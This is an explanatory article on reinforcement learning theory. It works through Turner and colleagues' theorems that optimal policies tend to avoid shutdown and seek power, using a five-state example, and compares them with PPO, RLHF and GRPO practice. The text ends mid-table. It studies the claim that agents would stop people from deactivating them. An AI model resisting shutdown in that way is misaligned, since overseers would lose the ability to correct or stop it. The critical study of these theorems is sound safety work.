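# Deep reinforcement learning practice and the tabular theory behind AI safety theorems

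## Markov decision processes, policies and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents act step by step, receive numerical rewards, and try to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each state change after an action, and rewards. In the 1950s, Richard Bellman worked out how to solve such models exactly, and textbooks still begin with his equations.

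Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many Markov decision processes (MDPs) where the agent can shut down or break, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper otherwise critical of such theorems, that most later ones build on the same model. The 2021 result concerns optimal policies, which are rules for choosing actions that no other rule outperforms, in MDPs with finitely many states. An engineer who trains a neural network with PPO (proximal policy optimization) or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) has no list of states and probably no optimal policy. Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in large environments, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Whether that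 expectation is reasonable depends on exactly what "state", "policy" and "optimal" mean.

### States, actions and policies

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. The transition function gives the dynamics of the MDP: $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Turner and colleagues define rewards on states, $R(s)$, which is enough here. Textbooks usually define them on state-action pairs, which is slightly more general.

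*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees instead of MDPs. Each final outcome in a tree has a utility, whereas an agent in an MDP moves through its states forever and collects reward along the way.

Consider a small example with five states, structured like a shutdown problem. The agent begins in "start". If it goes left, it enters "off" and stays there forever. If it goes right, it enters "hub", then moves to either A or B and stays there forever. The reward per step is 0 in start, 0.6 in off, 0.1 in hub, 0.7 in A and 0.2 in B. All transitions are deterministic.

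In game code, the end of an episode usually means that no more reward arrives. Turner and colleagues instead represent shutdown by a terminal state, where every action leads back to the same state and the agent keeps receiving that state's reward at every later step. One can read the reward of 0.6 for off as describing a goal that is met fairly well while the agent is off. If the reward for off were 0, as in game code, going right would be optimal for any agent that gave future rewards any weight.

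A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. More generally, a policy may also depend on the whole history of the interaction. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises. The example has four stationary deterministic policies, because the agent has a choice only in start and in hub, with two options in each.

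### Value and the discount factor

The value of a policy $\pi$ in a state $s$ is the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now at $\gamma=0.9$, and about 0.1% at $\gamma=0.5$. A reward of $c$ at every step forever adds up to $c/(1-\gamma)$, so infinite sums stay finite as long as $\gamma$ is below 1. $1/(1-\gamma)$ is often called the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 2 steps at $\gamma=0.5$.

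The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from $s$. An optimal policy achieves it from every state. The existence of such a policy needs proof, because the policy that does best from one state might do badly from another. Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun (2022) prove in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. No policy can do better by randomising or by using the history of earlier states and actions, so one can search a finite set of policies (four, in the example). Turner and colleagues consider only this set. An optimal policy need not be unique, because two actions can be equally good.

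### The Bellman equation and the example solved

Bellman's optimality equation ties the optimal value of each state to the optimal values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^*(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')$$

The best total from $s$ is the reward in $s$ plus the discounted best total from wherever the best action leads. The optimal values are the only values that satisfy this equation in every state, and a policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal. Removing the maximum and evaluating the expression for a single action $a$ gives the optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$.

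We can solve the equation in the example by hand, working backwards from the states where the agent stays for ever. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying in off is worth $0.6/0.1=6.0$, staying in A 7.0, and staying in B 2.0. From hub the agent should go to A, so hub is worth $0.1+0.9\times7.0=6.4$. Since 6.4 exceeds 6.0, going right is optimal. With $\gamma=0.5$, the same steps give 1.2 for off and $0.1+0.5\times1.4=0.8$ for hub, so the agent should go left.

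| State | Reward per step | Optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Optimal value, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 5.76 | 0.6 |
| off | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| hub | 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.7 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Setting the two values equal gives the point where the choice switches:

$$\frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}=0.1+\frac{0.7\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\gamma=\frac{5}{6}$$

Shutdown is optimal when $\gamma$ is below 5/6, because the poor reward in hub then outweighs the small permanent advantage of A over off. Above 5/6 the advantage of A is larger, and shutdown is suboptimal. At exactly 5/6 both actions are worth 3.6, so both are optimal. Since the discount factor alone can change whether shutdown is optimal, a claim about "the optimal policy" is incomplete without a value for $\gamma$.

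Value iteration approximates the solution to the Bellman equation, even when the equation is too hard to solve by hand. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, such as zero, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation, takes the results as new guesses, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. The number of sweeps needed for a given accuracy grows linearly with the effective horizon (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*), so planning takes more computation when $\gamma$ is closer to 1.

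With $\gamma=0.9$ and initial guesses of zero, the estimates after $k$ sweeps are $6.0-6.0\times0.9^k$ for off and $6.4-7.0\times0.9^k$ for hub. The first sweep gives 0.6 and 0.1. Off is ahead by 3.42 to 3.39 after eight sweeps, and hub overtakes it at the ninth. Acting on the estimates after eight sweeps would therefore send the agent to off. This would reduce the value from start only modestly, from 5.76 to 5.4, but the agent would choose shutdown when the optimal policy avoids it, and that choice is the subject of a shutdown theorem.

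Every sweep of value iteration uses the transition probabilities $P$ for every state and action, so they must be known. PPO learns from sampled experience and does not need an explicit $P$.

### Visits and average reward

Proofs about many reward functions at once need a way to separate what the agent can do from what it gets for doing it. The state-visit distribution does this. For a policy $\pi$ and a first state $s$ it lists, for each state, the discounted number of times that the agent is there:

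$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}]$$

The vector $\mathbf{e}_{s}$ has a 1 in the entry for state $s$ and 0 elsewhere. The value of the policy is the sum over states of the visits to each state times that state's reward, $V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)^{\top}\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector of rewards. In the example, from start and with $\gamma=0.9$, the four policies produce three different visit distributions, because the choice in hub makes no difference to an agent that goes left.

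| Route | start | off | hub | A | B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left to off | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.40 |
| right, then A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 5.76 |
| right, then B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 1.71 |

The visits depend on the dynamics, the policy and $\gamma$, and the rewards appear only in the last column, so one can change the rewards and see which route is best without recomputing the visits. Each row of visits adds up to 10, the effective horizon. Chi and colleagues, like most textbooks, multiply the visits by $1-\gamma$ so that each row adds up to 1 and forms a probability distribution.

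Multiplying a policy's discounted visit counts by $1-\gamma$ and letting $\gamma$ approach 1 gives the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state. Average reward is the reward per step under those shares, and a policy is average-optimal if it maximises this from every state. Turner and colleagues state their broadest results for this criterion. In the example, going right and then to A averages 0.7 and going to off averages 0.6, so the average-optimal policy goes right. Rewards that the agent receives only once don't affect the average, so the same policy would be optimal even if the reward at hub were −100.

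The criterion also ignores differences that matter to any discounting agent. If the reward for off were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the two routes would have the same average reward, but going left would be strictly better for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers typically train Atari agents to maximise discounted reward but report the undiscounted score per episode. Doing this in the five-state example with $\gamma=0.5$ would train an agent toward off, while the reported score would favour A in any episode longer than seven steps. A network that is suboptimal for the reported score may therefore be close to optimal for its training objective.

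### Tables and networks

The value function in the example is a list of five numbers. A problem is tabular when it has few enough states to store a separate value or action probability for each, and most exact methods assume this. An Atari 2600 game also has finitely many states, but the console's 128 bytes of working memory alone allow $2^{1024}$ configurations, about $10^{308}$, though play may reach only a tiny fraction of them. For a conversational agent, *Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the transcript so far as the state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{4699}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and current language models read far longer ones. Engineers therefore use function approximation, which replaces the table with a parametrised function, such as a neural network, that computes action probabilities for any state from one shared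 set of weights. Changing the weights to improve the action in one state also alters the actions in others.

The theorem that an optimal policy exists holds for any finite number of states, including $10^{4699}$, so size alone doesn't put such systems outside the theory. The transcript or the screen may still omit relevant information. Castro argues that Atari screens do, which is one reason networks usually receive several recent frames at once. Function approximation removes the freedom to choose the action in each state independently of the others, which the optimal policy may require.

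A single weight is enough to show this in the example. Suppose that A lies to the left of hub and B to the right, and that one number $p$ sets the probability of turning left in both start and hub. No value of $p$ gives the optimal policy at $\gamma=0.9$, which turns right in start and then left in hub. The value of the policy from start is $1.71+7.74p-4.05p^2$, which peaks at about 5.41 when $p\approx0.96$, compared with 5.76 for the optimal policy. The best available policy randomises, which the theorem on optimal policies seemed to make unnecessary, and it ends in off 96% of the time, although the optimal policy never goes there. A large network has billions of weights and can tell start from hub, so its constraints will be less crude.

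## A theorem about shutdown, worked through

In the five-state example, the policy with the highest average reward goes right and never enters the off state, but this result covers only one reward function. Turner and colleagues hold the dynamics fixed, vary the reward function, and ask whether optimal policies avoid shutdown under most reward functions. Their broadest answer is Theorem 6.13. The main step of its proof swaps the rewards of two states, which is easy to do by hand in the example.

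### Orbits and "most"

There are infinitely many reward functions on five states, so "most reward functions" has no meaning without a way to count them. Turner and colleagues count within finite sets called orbits. The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function you can get by rearranging its values among the states. The rewards in the example (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7) are all different, so the orbit has 5! = 120 members. A reward function that assigns 1 to one state and 0 to the others has an orbit of only five, because swapping zeros changes nothing.

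Now take two quantities that depend on the reward function, $f_1$ and $f_2$. In the paper's sense, $f_1$ is at least as large as $f_2$ for most reward functions if every orbit satisfies

$$\left|\{R' : f_1(R')>f_2(R')\}\right|\;\ge\;\left|\{R' : f_1(R')<f_2(R')\}\right|$$

where $R'$ runs over the members of the orbit. This differs from the everyday meaning of "most" in two ways. An even split is enough, and ties count for neither side. But the inequality has to hold in every orbit, not just on average. To rule out a universal even split, the paper adds conditions under which the reverse inequality fails, so that at least one orbit has a real majority.

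The paper states all this for probability distributions over reward functions. A single reward function is the special case in which one function has all the probability. If a distribution draws each state's reward independently from the same source, permuting the states doesn't change the distribution, so its orbit has one member and "most" reduces to comparing two probabilities.

### The theorem and its corollary

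Whether a policy is average-optimal depends only on where the agent spends its time in the long run. Here, an outcome is a possible set of long-run time shares (the paper's term is "recurrent state distribution"). The three outcomes from start are all the time in off, all in A, and all in B. Hub isn't included because the agent can't stay there. In a larger environment, an outcome can also be a loop, such as a patrol that spends half its time in each of two rooms.

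The average reward of ending in off, A or B is the reward in that state, so the rewards in start and hub don't matter. By symmetry, each of the three end states has the highest reward of the three in a third of the 120 permutations. Off is therefore the best place to end in 40 permutations, and A or B is best in the other 80.

Theorem 6.13 extends this comparison to larger environments. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of outcomes that the agent can reach from the same state. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states turns every outcome in $D'$ into an outcome in $D$, so that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$. Suppose also that $D$ and $D'$ share no states with any other outcome that is uniquely best for some reward function. Then for most reward functions, $D$ is at least as likely as $D'$ to contain an average-optimal outcome. The reverse fails if $D$ also has an outcome outside the copy that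 is uniquely best for some reward function.

For instance, a robot might have to choose between a door to one room and a door to two more rooms just like it, with no way back. If we swap each position in the single room with the matching position in one of the other two, everything the robot could do forever in the single room becomes something it could do forever in the other room. Average-optimal robots therefore tend to choose the door to two rooms.

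Corollary 6.14 covers single states where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach two such states with certainty, then most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere other than the first. If there is a third, the reverse statement fails. In the example, the three states are off, A and B. Off is terminal, so the agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. The conclusion is weaker for a state that the agent can leave. Turner and colleagues point out that average-optimal robots tend not to idle forever on one particular spot in a room, but they may well pass through it.

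They also apply the corollary to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding its score. In one position, going left means immediate death and a "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions make it average-optimal not to go left. If every final state has a different reward and the agent can choose among 1,000 besides "game over", then "game over" is best in only one in 1,001 permutations of the rewards. The theorem guarantees only that it is best in at most half. The paper leaves open whether a million different exchanges would guarantee a larger majority than a single one.

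### The proof

The proof of the corollary takes five steps, written here for the example.

1. List the outcomes. For each policy, compute from the transition probabilities the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. From start this gives off, A and B.
2. Score the outcomes. Multiply the time shares by the rewards and add up. The three scores are $r_{\text{off}}$, $r_A$ and $r_B$.
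3. Pick the best. An average-optimal agent ends in an outcome with the highest score.
4. Exchange two rewards. Take any reward function for which off has strictly the highest score, and swap the rewards of off and A. Now A pays more than off, so going right is strictly better.
5. Count. Swapping the same two rewards again restores the original function, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each permutation in which off is best has its own partner in which going right is best. Within an orbit, the permutations that send the agent to off can't outnumber the others.

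In the example, the swap pairs the 40 permutations where off is best with the 40 where A is best. The 40 where B is best are unpaired, which makes the majority strict.

The general theorem needs a longer version of step 4, because the outcomes may be loops. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the matrix that exchanges the states, and suppose that under rewards $\mathbf{r}$ the best outcome in $D'$ beats the best in $D$. After the exchange the rewards are $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{r}$, and

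$$\max_{\mathbf{d}\in D}\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{r}\;\ge\;\max_{\mathbf{d}\in D'}\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{r}\;>\;\max_{\mathbf{d}\in D}\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{r}\;\ge\;\max_{\mathbf{d}\in D'}\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{r}$$

The first inequality holds because $D$ contains the exchanged version of every outcome in $D'$, and an exchanged outcome earns under the exchanged rewards what the original earned under the original ones. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption. The last holds for the same reason as the first, since exchanging twice restores the original. Together, the inequalities show that $D$ beats $D'$ under the exchanged rewards. The outcomes outside both sets share no states with them, so the exchange can leave their scores unchanged, and none of them can overtake the best outcome in $D$.

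### Discounting and the step through hub

The count of 80 to 40 compares average rewards. With discounting, the agent also cares about the reward in hub, which it must pass through to reach A or B. Going right is better than going left when

$$(1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{hub}}+\gamma\max(r_A,r_B)\;>\;r_{\text{off}}$$

This compares the two routes' values from start, leaving out the reward in start and rescaling by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weight on hub's reward goes to 0. For the rewards in the example, checking all 120 permutations shows that the split is exactly 80 to 40 in favour of going right whenever $\gamma$ is above 6/7, which includes $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.5$ it is 72 to 48. Close to $\gamma=0$ the agent only compares the rewards in hub and off, and the split is 60 to 60.

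Some other orbits favor shutdown. With rewards of 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1000 and $\gamma=0.5$, going left to shutdown is optimal in 70 permutations and going right in only 50. An agent that goes right can choose between A and B but can't avoid hub, and one more unavoidable state is a serious risk when a few of the rewards are terrible. The split of 80 to 40 returns only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.999. For any given $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, spacing the five rewards widely enough produces the same 70 to 50 majority for shutdown, so no single discount factor counts as "near 1" for all reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove their broad result for average reward and leave the connection to optimal policies at $\gamma\approx1$ to future work.

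A probability distribution over rewards gives a smoother picture. Suppose that each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The left side of the inequality is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Call it $y$. A uniform draw for off falls below $y$ with probability $y$, so the probability that going right is optimal equals the mean of $y$. The mean of $r_{\text{hub}}$ is 1/2. The larger of two uniform draws is below $x$ with probability $x^2$, which makes its mean $\int_0^1(1-x^2)\,dx=2/3$. Therefore

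$$\Pr(\text{right is optimal})=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{2\gamma}{3}=\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{6}$$

This is 0.5 at $\gamma=0$, 0.65 at $\gamma=0.9$, and 2/3 in the limit, the same share as 80 out of 120.

Proposition 6.9 in the same paper covers every discount factor, but its conditions are stricter. The discounted visits after the favoured action must contain a copy of the discounted visits after the other, which means some exchange of states turns every route through the other action into a route through the favoured one. In the example, the route to off visits two states (start and off), while each route through hub visits three. Relabelling states doesn't change how many a route visits, so the proposition doesn't apply. The orbit with rewards down to −1000 shows that its conclusion is also false here.

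Small changes to the environment restore the symmetry. If the left route also passed through an intermediate state before reaching off, an exchange could match that state with hub and off with A, and going right would be optimal for most reward functions at every $\gamma$. Letting the agent wait in hub indefinitely would also work, because waiting there matches staying in off. So whether the stronger result holds depends on details such as whether the agent has a "do nothing" action.

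### POWER

The proof of the shutdown result never mentions power, although the title of the paper does. Turner and colleagues define power separately, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average optimal value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

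Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in $s$ now, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the measure finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

In the off state, the agent collects $R(\text{off})$ forever, so $V^*-R(\text{off})=\gamma R(\text{off})/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ leaves $R(\text{off})$. With independent uniform rewards, its mean is 1/2. In the hub state, the agent moves to the better of A and B, so the same calculation leaves $\max(R(A),R(B))$, with a mean of 2/3. Both means hold for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Going right therefore leads to a state with more POWER, so in the paper's terms it seeks more POWER than going left. The term only compares the two actions, and both reduce the agent's POWER, which at start, where all three endings are still open, approaches 3/4 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

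An action can seek POWER without tending to be optimal. With the widely spaced rewards and $\gamma=0.5$, hub has more POWER than off in 80 of the 120 permutations (treating each permutation as a distribution on one reward function), yet going left is optimal in 70. The paper also gives a counterexample, in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal with probability only 1/3. POWER is based on a mean, whereas the probability of being optimal depends on how often an action comes out ahead, not by how much.

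### Where the proof uses each assumption

Each assumption enters the proof at particular steps.

| Assumption | Steps | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | 1, 3, 5 | A finite list of outcomes with a best entry, and a finite orbit |
| The policy is a function of the true state | 1 | A free choice of action in every state |
| Fixed dynamics that the analyst can inspect | 1, 4 | The same known list of outcomes before and after the exchange |
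| Reward depends on the state | 2, 4 | A reward for each state that the exchange can move |
| γ near 1 | 2 | Rewards on the way to an outcome drop out |
| Exact optimality | 3 | The agent picks the best outcome, however small its lead |
| Equal weight on every permutation | 5 | A count can serve as a likelihood |

With infinitely many states, there may be no optimal policy. For example, in an endless corridor, stopping after $n$ steps might earn an average reward of $1-1/n$, while walking forever earns 0. Stopping one step later is always better, so there is no optimal policy for step 3 to pick. The proof works for any finite number of states, though listing the outcomes of a real system is a separate problem.

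The agent must also be able to tell the states apart. If it reacts only to what it currently sees, and start and hub look the same, a deterministic policy must go left in both or right in both. When A lies to the left of hub, such a policy reaches off or B, but never A. Each is best in 60 permutations, so there is no longer a majority for avoiding shutdown. An agent that remembers having moved once could reach A, which would restore the majority.

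The analyst needs to know the dynamics well enough to find the exchange of states, and a little randomness can destroy it. Suppose that in hub, aiming for A leads to B one time in five, and vice versa. Going right now leads to an 80/20 mixture of A and B, which no exchange of states can match with the certainty of off, so the theorem doesn't apply. With rewards from 0 to −1000, off is now average-optimal in 80 permutations and going right in only 40. If rewards are independent and uniform, going right is still average-optimal with probability 0.6, so it remains favoured on average but is no longer guaranteed to be favoured in every orbit. The corollary wouldn't cover a Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts either, because the player could no longer reach any particular final screen with certainty.

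Rewards that depend on more than the current state create a different difficulty. Suppose the reward for being off depended on how the shutdown happened, and the agent could choose among three ways of shutting down. To keep reward a function of the state, the analyst would have to split the off state into three. Three of the five outcomes would then be shutdown, and the conclusion from Theorem 6.13 would reverse, with shutdown average-optimal in three fifths of the permutations. The result therefore depends on how the analyst divides the world into states. The argument for shutdown avoidance rests mostly on the judgement that being off is one state, or a few, while being on covers many.

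Exact optimality matters less in this example than one might expect. Suppose we keep the original rewards but let the agent fall short of the best average reward by up to 0.1. In 64 permutations it must still go right, in 24 it must go to off, and in 32 it could do either. But a tolerance of 0.1 is small compared with rewards that run from 0 to 0.7, and the proof does not establish how far a trained agent falls short.

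Weighting all permutations equally is perhaps the hardest assumption to defend for an actual system. If a robot receives 1 for every state in which a parcel is at the right address and 0 otherwise, the orbit of its reward function consists mostly of functions that reward arbitrary collections of states and that no engineer would write. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find members that don't reward harmful power-seeking. This claim about reward design is plausible, but the count can't establish it. In the five-state example, such a member is easy to find by assigning the highest reward to the off state.

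### The authors' own caveats

Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also warn that most real tasks are partially observable and that irregular randomness can make the required symmetry hard to satisfy. They hadn't worked out when POWER-seeking by one agent takes power away from others, and the five-state example can't be used to study this because it contains only one agent. Their results, they write, "do not mathematically *prove*" that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power. In the discussion section, however, they make a bolder claim, that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This extrapolates from the theorem to a world with people in it, whose actions the dynamics would have to include.

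The published paper treats optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents". A footnote in a later version, partially preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, qualifies this. It says the paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and not true in others. Before step 1 of the proof, the theorem therefore takes for granted a connection between the reward function that engineers use in training and the one that the agent is supposed to maximise.

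Turner went further in a note dated 16 May 2023 on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the theory. He wrote that the post's narrow technical claims were correct, but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it relied on an unrealistic picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning. People other than Turner also debate whether optimal policies are worth studying at all. He pointed readers to a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which keeps the exchange in step 4 but doesn't require the agent to be optimal.

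## What PPO and RLHF practice teaches, and where it stops short

Step 3 of the proof picks the best outcome from a complete list, which engineers training an agent with PPO don't have. They have a network, an environment or a set of prompts, and a way to score what the agent does. Because the exact answer to the five-state example is known, running PPO on it shows what PPO computes.

### One PPO update by hand

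*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop with two phases. First, the program runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and records the states, actions and rewards. Then it adjusts the network's weights in several passes over these records, discards the records, and starts again with the new policy.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the current policy chooses between left and right with equal probability in start and in hub. The agent has no choices in off, A and B, so they are worth 6.0, 7.0 and 2.0 as before. Hub is worth $0.1+0.9\,(0.5\times7.0+0.5\times2.0)=4.15$, compared with 6.4 under the optimal policy, because this agent goes to B half the time. Start is worth $0.9\,(0.5\times6.0+0.5\times4.15)\approx4.57$.

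PPO usually trains a second network to predict these values from the recorded rewards. We can assume here that its predictions are exact. The program then estimates the advantage of each recorded action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

This gives $0.9\times6.0-4.57=0.83$ for going left in start and $-0.83$ for going right. Most implementations use generalized advantage estimation, which adds the later one-step terms with shrinking weights:

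$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

With the common setting $\lambda=0.95$, the estimate for going right also depends on which action the agent picks in hub. Its second term is $+2.25$ if the agent picks A and $-2.25$ if it picks B.

| Route from start | Expected share of the data | Estimated advantage of the first move |
|---|---|---|
| left to off | 1/2 | 0.83 |
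| right, then A | 1/4 | 1.09 |
| right, then B | 1/4 | −2.76 |

Going right looks good in one record and terrible in another. The two estimates still average −0.83, which is why engineers collect large batches.

The policy gradient multiplies each estimated advantage by the direction in weight space that makes the recorded action more likely, and averages the results over all $N$ recorded actions:

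$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

In start, this raises the probability of going left, into shutdown, although the optimal policy at $\gamma=0.9$ goes right. The calculation is correct, because an agent that chooses at random in hub does better by going to off. In hub the gradient favours A. If $q$ is the probability of choosing A there, going right is worth $1.71+4.05q$, which exceeds the 5.40 for going left only when $q$ is above 0.91. Until then, every exact update pushes the agent towards off, and the more often it goes there, the fewer visits to hub it has to learn from.

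Big steps on a small sample can ruin a policy, so PPO limits them. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)$$

where clip forces $\rho$ into the given interval and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If the data contain the three routes in their expected shares, this average is 0 at the old policy, 0.17 when the probability of going left in start is 0.6, and 0.11 when it is 0.7. Its peak is exactly at 0.6. An update that fully maximises the clipped objective therefore moves the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.6 and stops. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further, and a gradient step that is too large can still overshoot.

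The evidence for clipping is experimental. Schulman and colleagues trained agents on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty on large policy changes, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random. Nobody computed the optimal value of any of the tasks, so the scores don't show how close any run came to optimal.

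*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks PPO among the most popular algorithms that learn from the current policy's own data, so many engineers first learn the words "value" and "policy" through it. They work with one reward function and change the policy in small steps, whereas Turner and colleagues vary the reward function and directly analyze the optimal policy for each. Reproducing the count of 80 to 40 with PPO would take 120 training runs, one per permutation, and each would have to reach the optimum, which PPO doesn't guarantee.

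### Reward models and the penalty for drifting

RLHF applies the same methods to language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples. Next, the model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, people choose the answer they prefer in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, engineers train the language model, usually with PPO, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

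The reward model rests on a simple assumption about human choices, the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

$$p(y_2\succ y_1)=\frac{e^{r(y_2)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

If the rewards are 0 and 1, people choose the second answer about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change that percentage. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if its size varies from prompt to prompt. Human choices therefore can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by such shifts.

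The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it has seen. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

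RLHF can be treated as an MDP whose state is the transcript. Its dynamics are trivial, since choosing a token adds it to the text, and the reward arrives at the end. But the KL penalty depends on the probabilities the policy assigns, so two policies that write the same answer can receive different penalised rewards. In Turner and colleagues' theorem, the reward depends only on the state.

In the usual RLHF setup, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the reward model supplies the signal for training both the policy and a value function. The value function estimates how the current model's answers will score, not how the best possible answer would score.

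### Reasoning models and agents

Since 2024, much of the reinforcement learning on reasoning models has used a program to compute rewards. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or runs tests on the model's code. These tasks need no reward model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also removes the value network.

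GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct answer an advantage of $0.75/0.433=1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and GRPO updates the weights using a clipped objective like PPO's. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

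The group mean replaces the value network, estimating the current policy's value at the prompt from eight samples. Engineers can't tell from a mean of 0.25 whether a better policy would solve the problem every time, or whether the checker rejects a correct solution.

Agent training adds an environment that responds to the model's actions. A coding agent issues a command, reads the output, edits a file, and may receive its only reward when the tests run at the end. The transcript includes the command outputs, but engineers normally leave those tokens out of the policy gradient because the policy didn't choose them. The environment's dynamics affect training only through the outputs the agent happens to receive. Listing the agent's possible outcomes, as step 1 of the proof requires, would take a model of the whole computer.

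*Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 guide by Ghoshana Bista with the same title as the textbook by Agarwal and colleagues, covers topics from Bellman's equations to RLHF and reasoning models, and extends its notation to rewards from verifiers. Bista lists the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as one of the practical pitfalls of the classical methods.

### The same words for different objects

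An engineer may know all of this well and still misread a theorem, because the theorem uses familiar words for other objects.

| Word | In PPO and RLHF work | In theorems about optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
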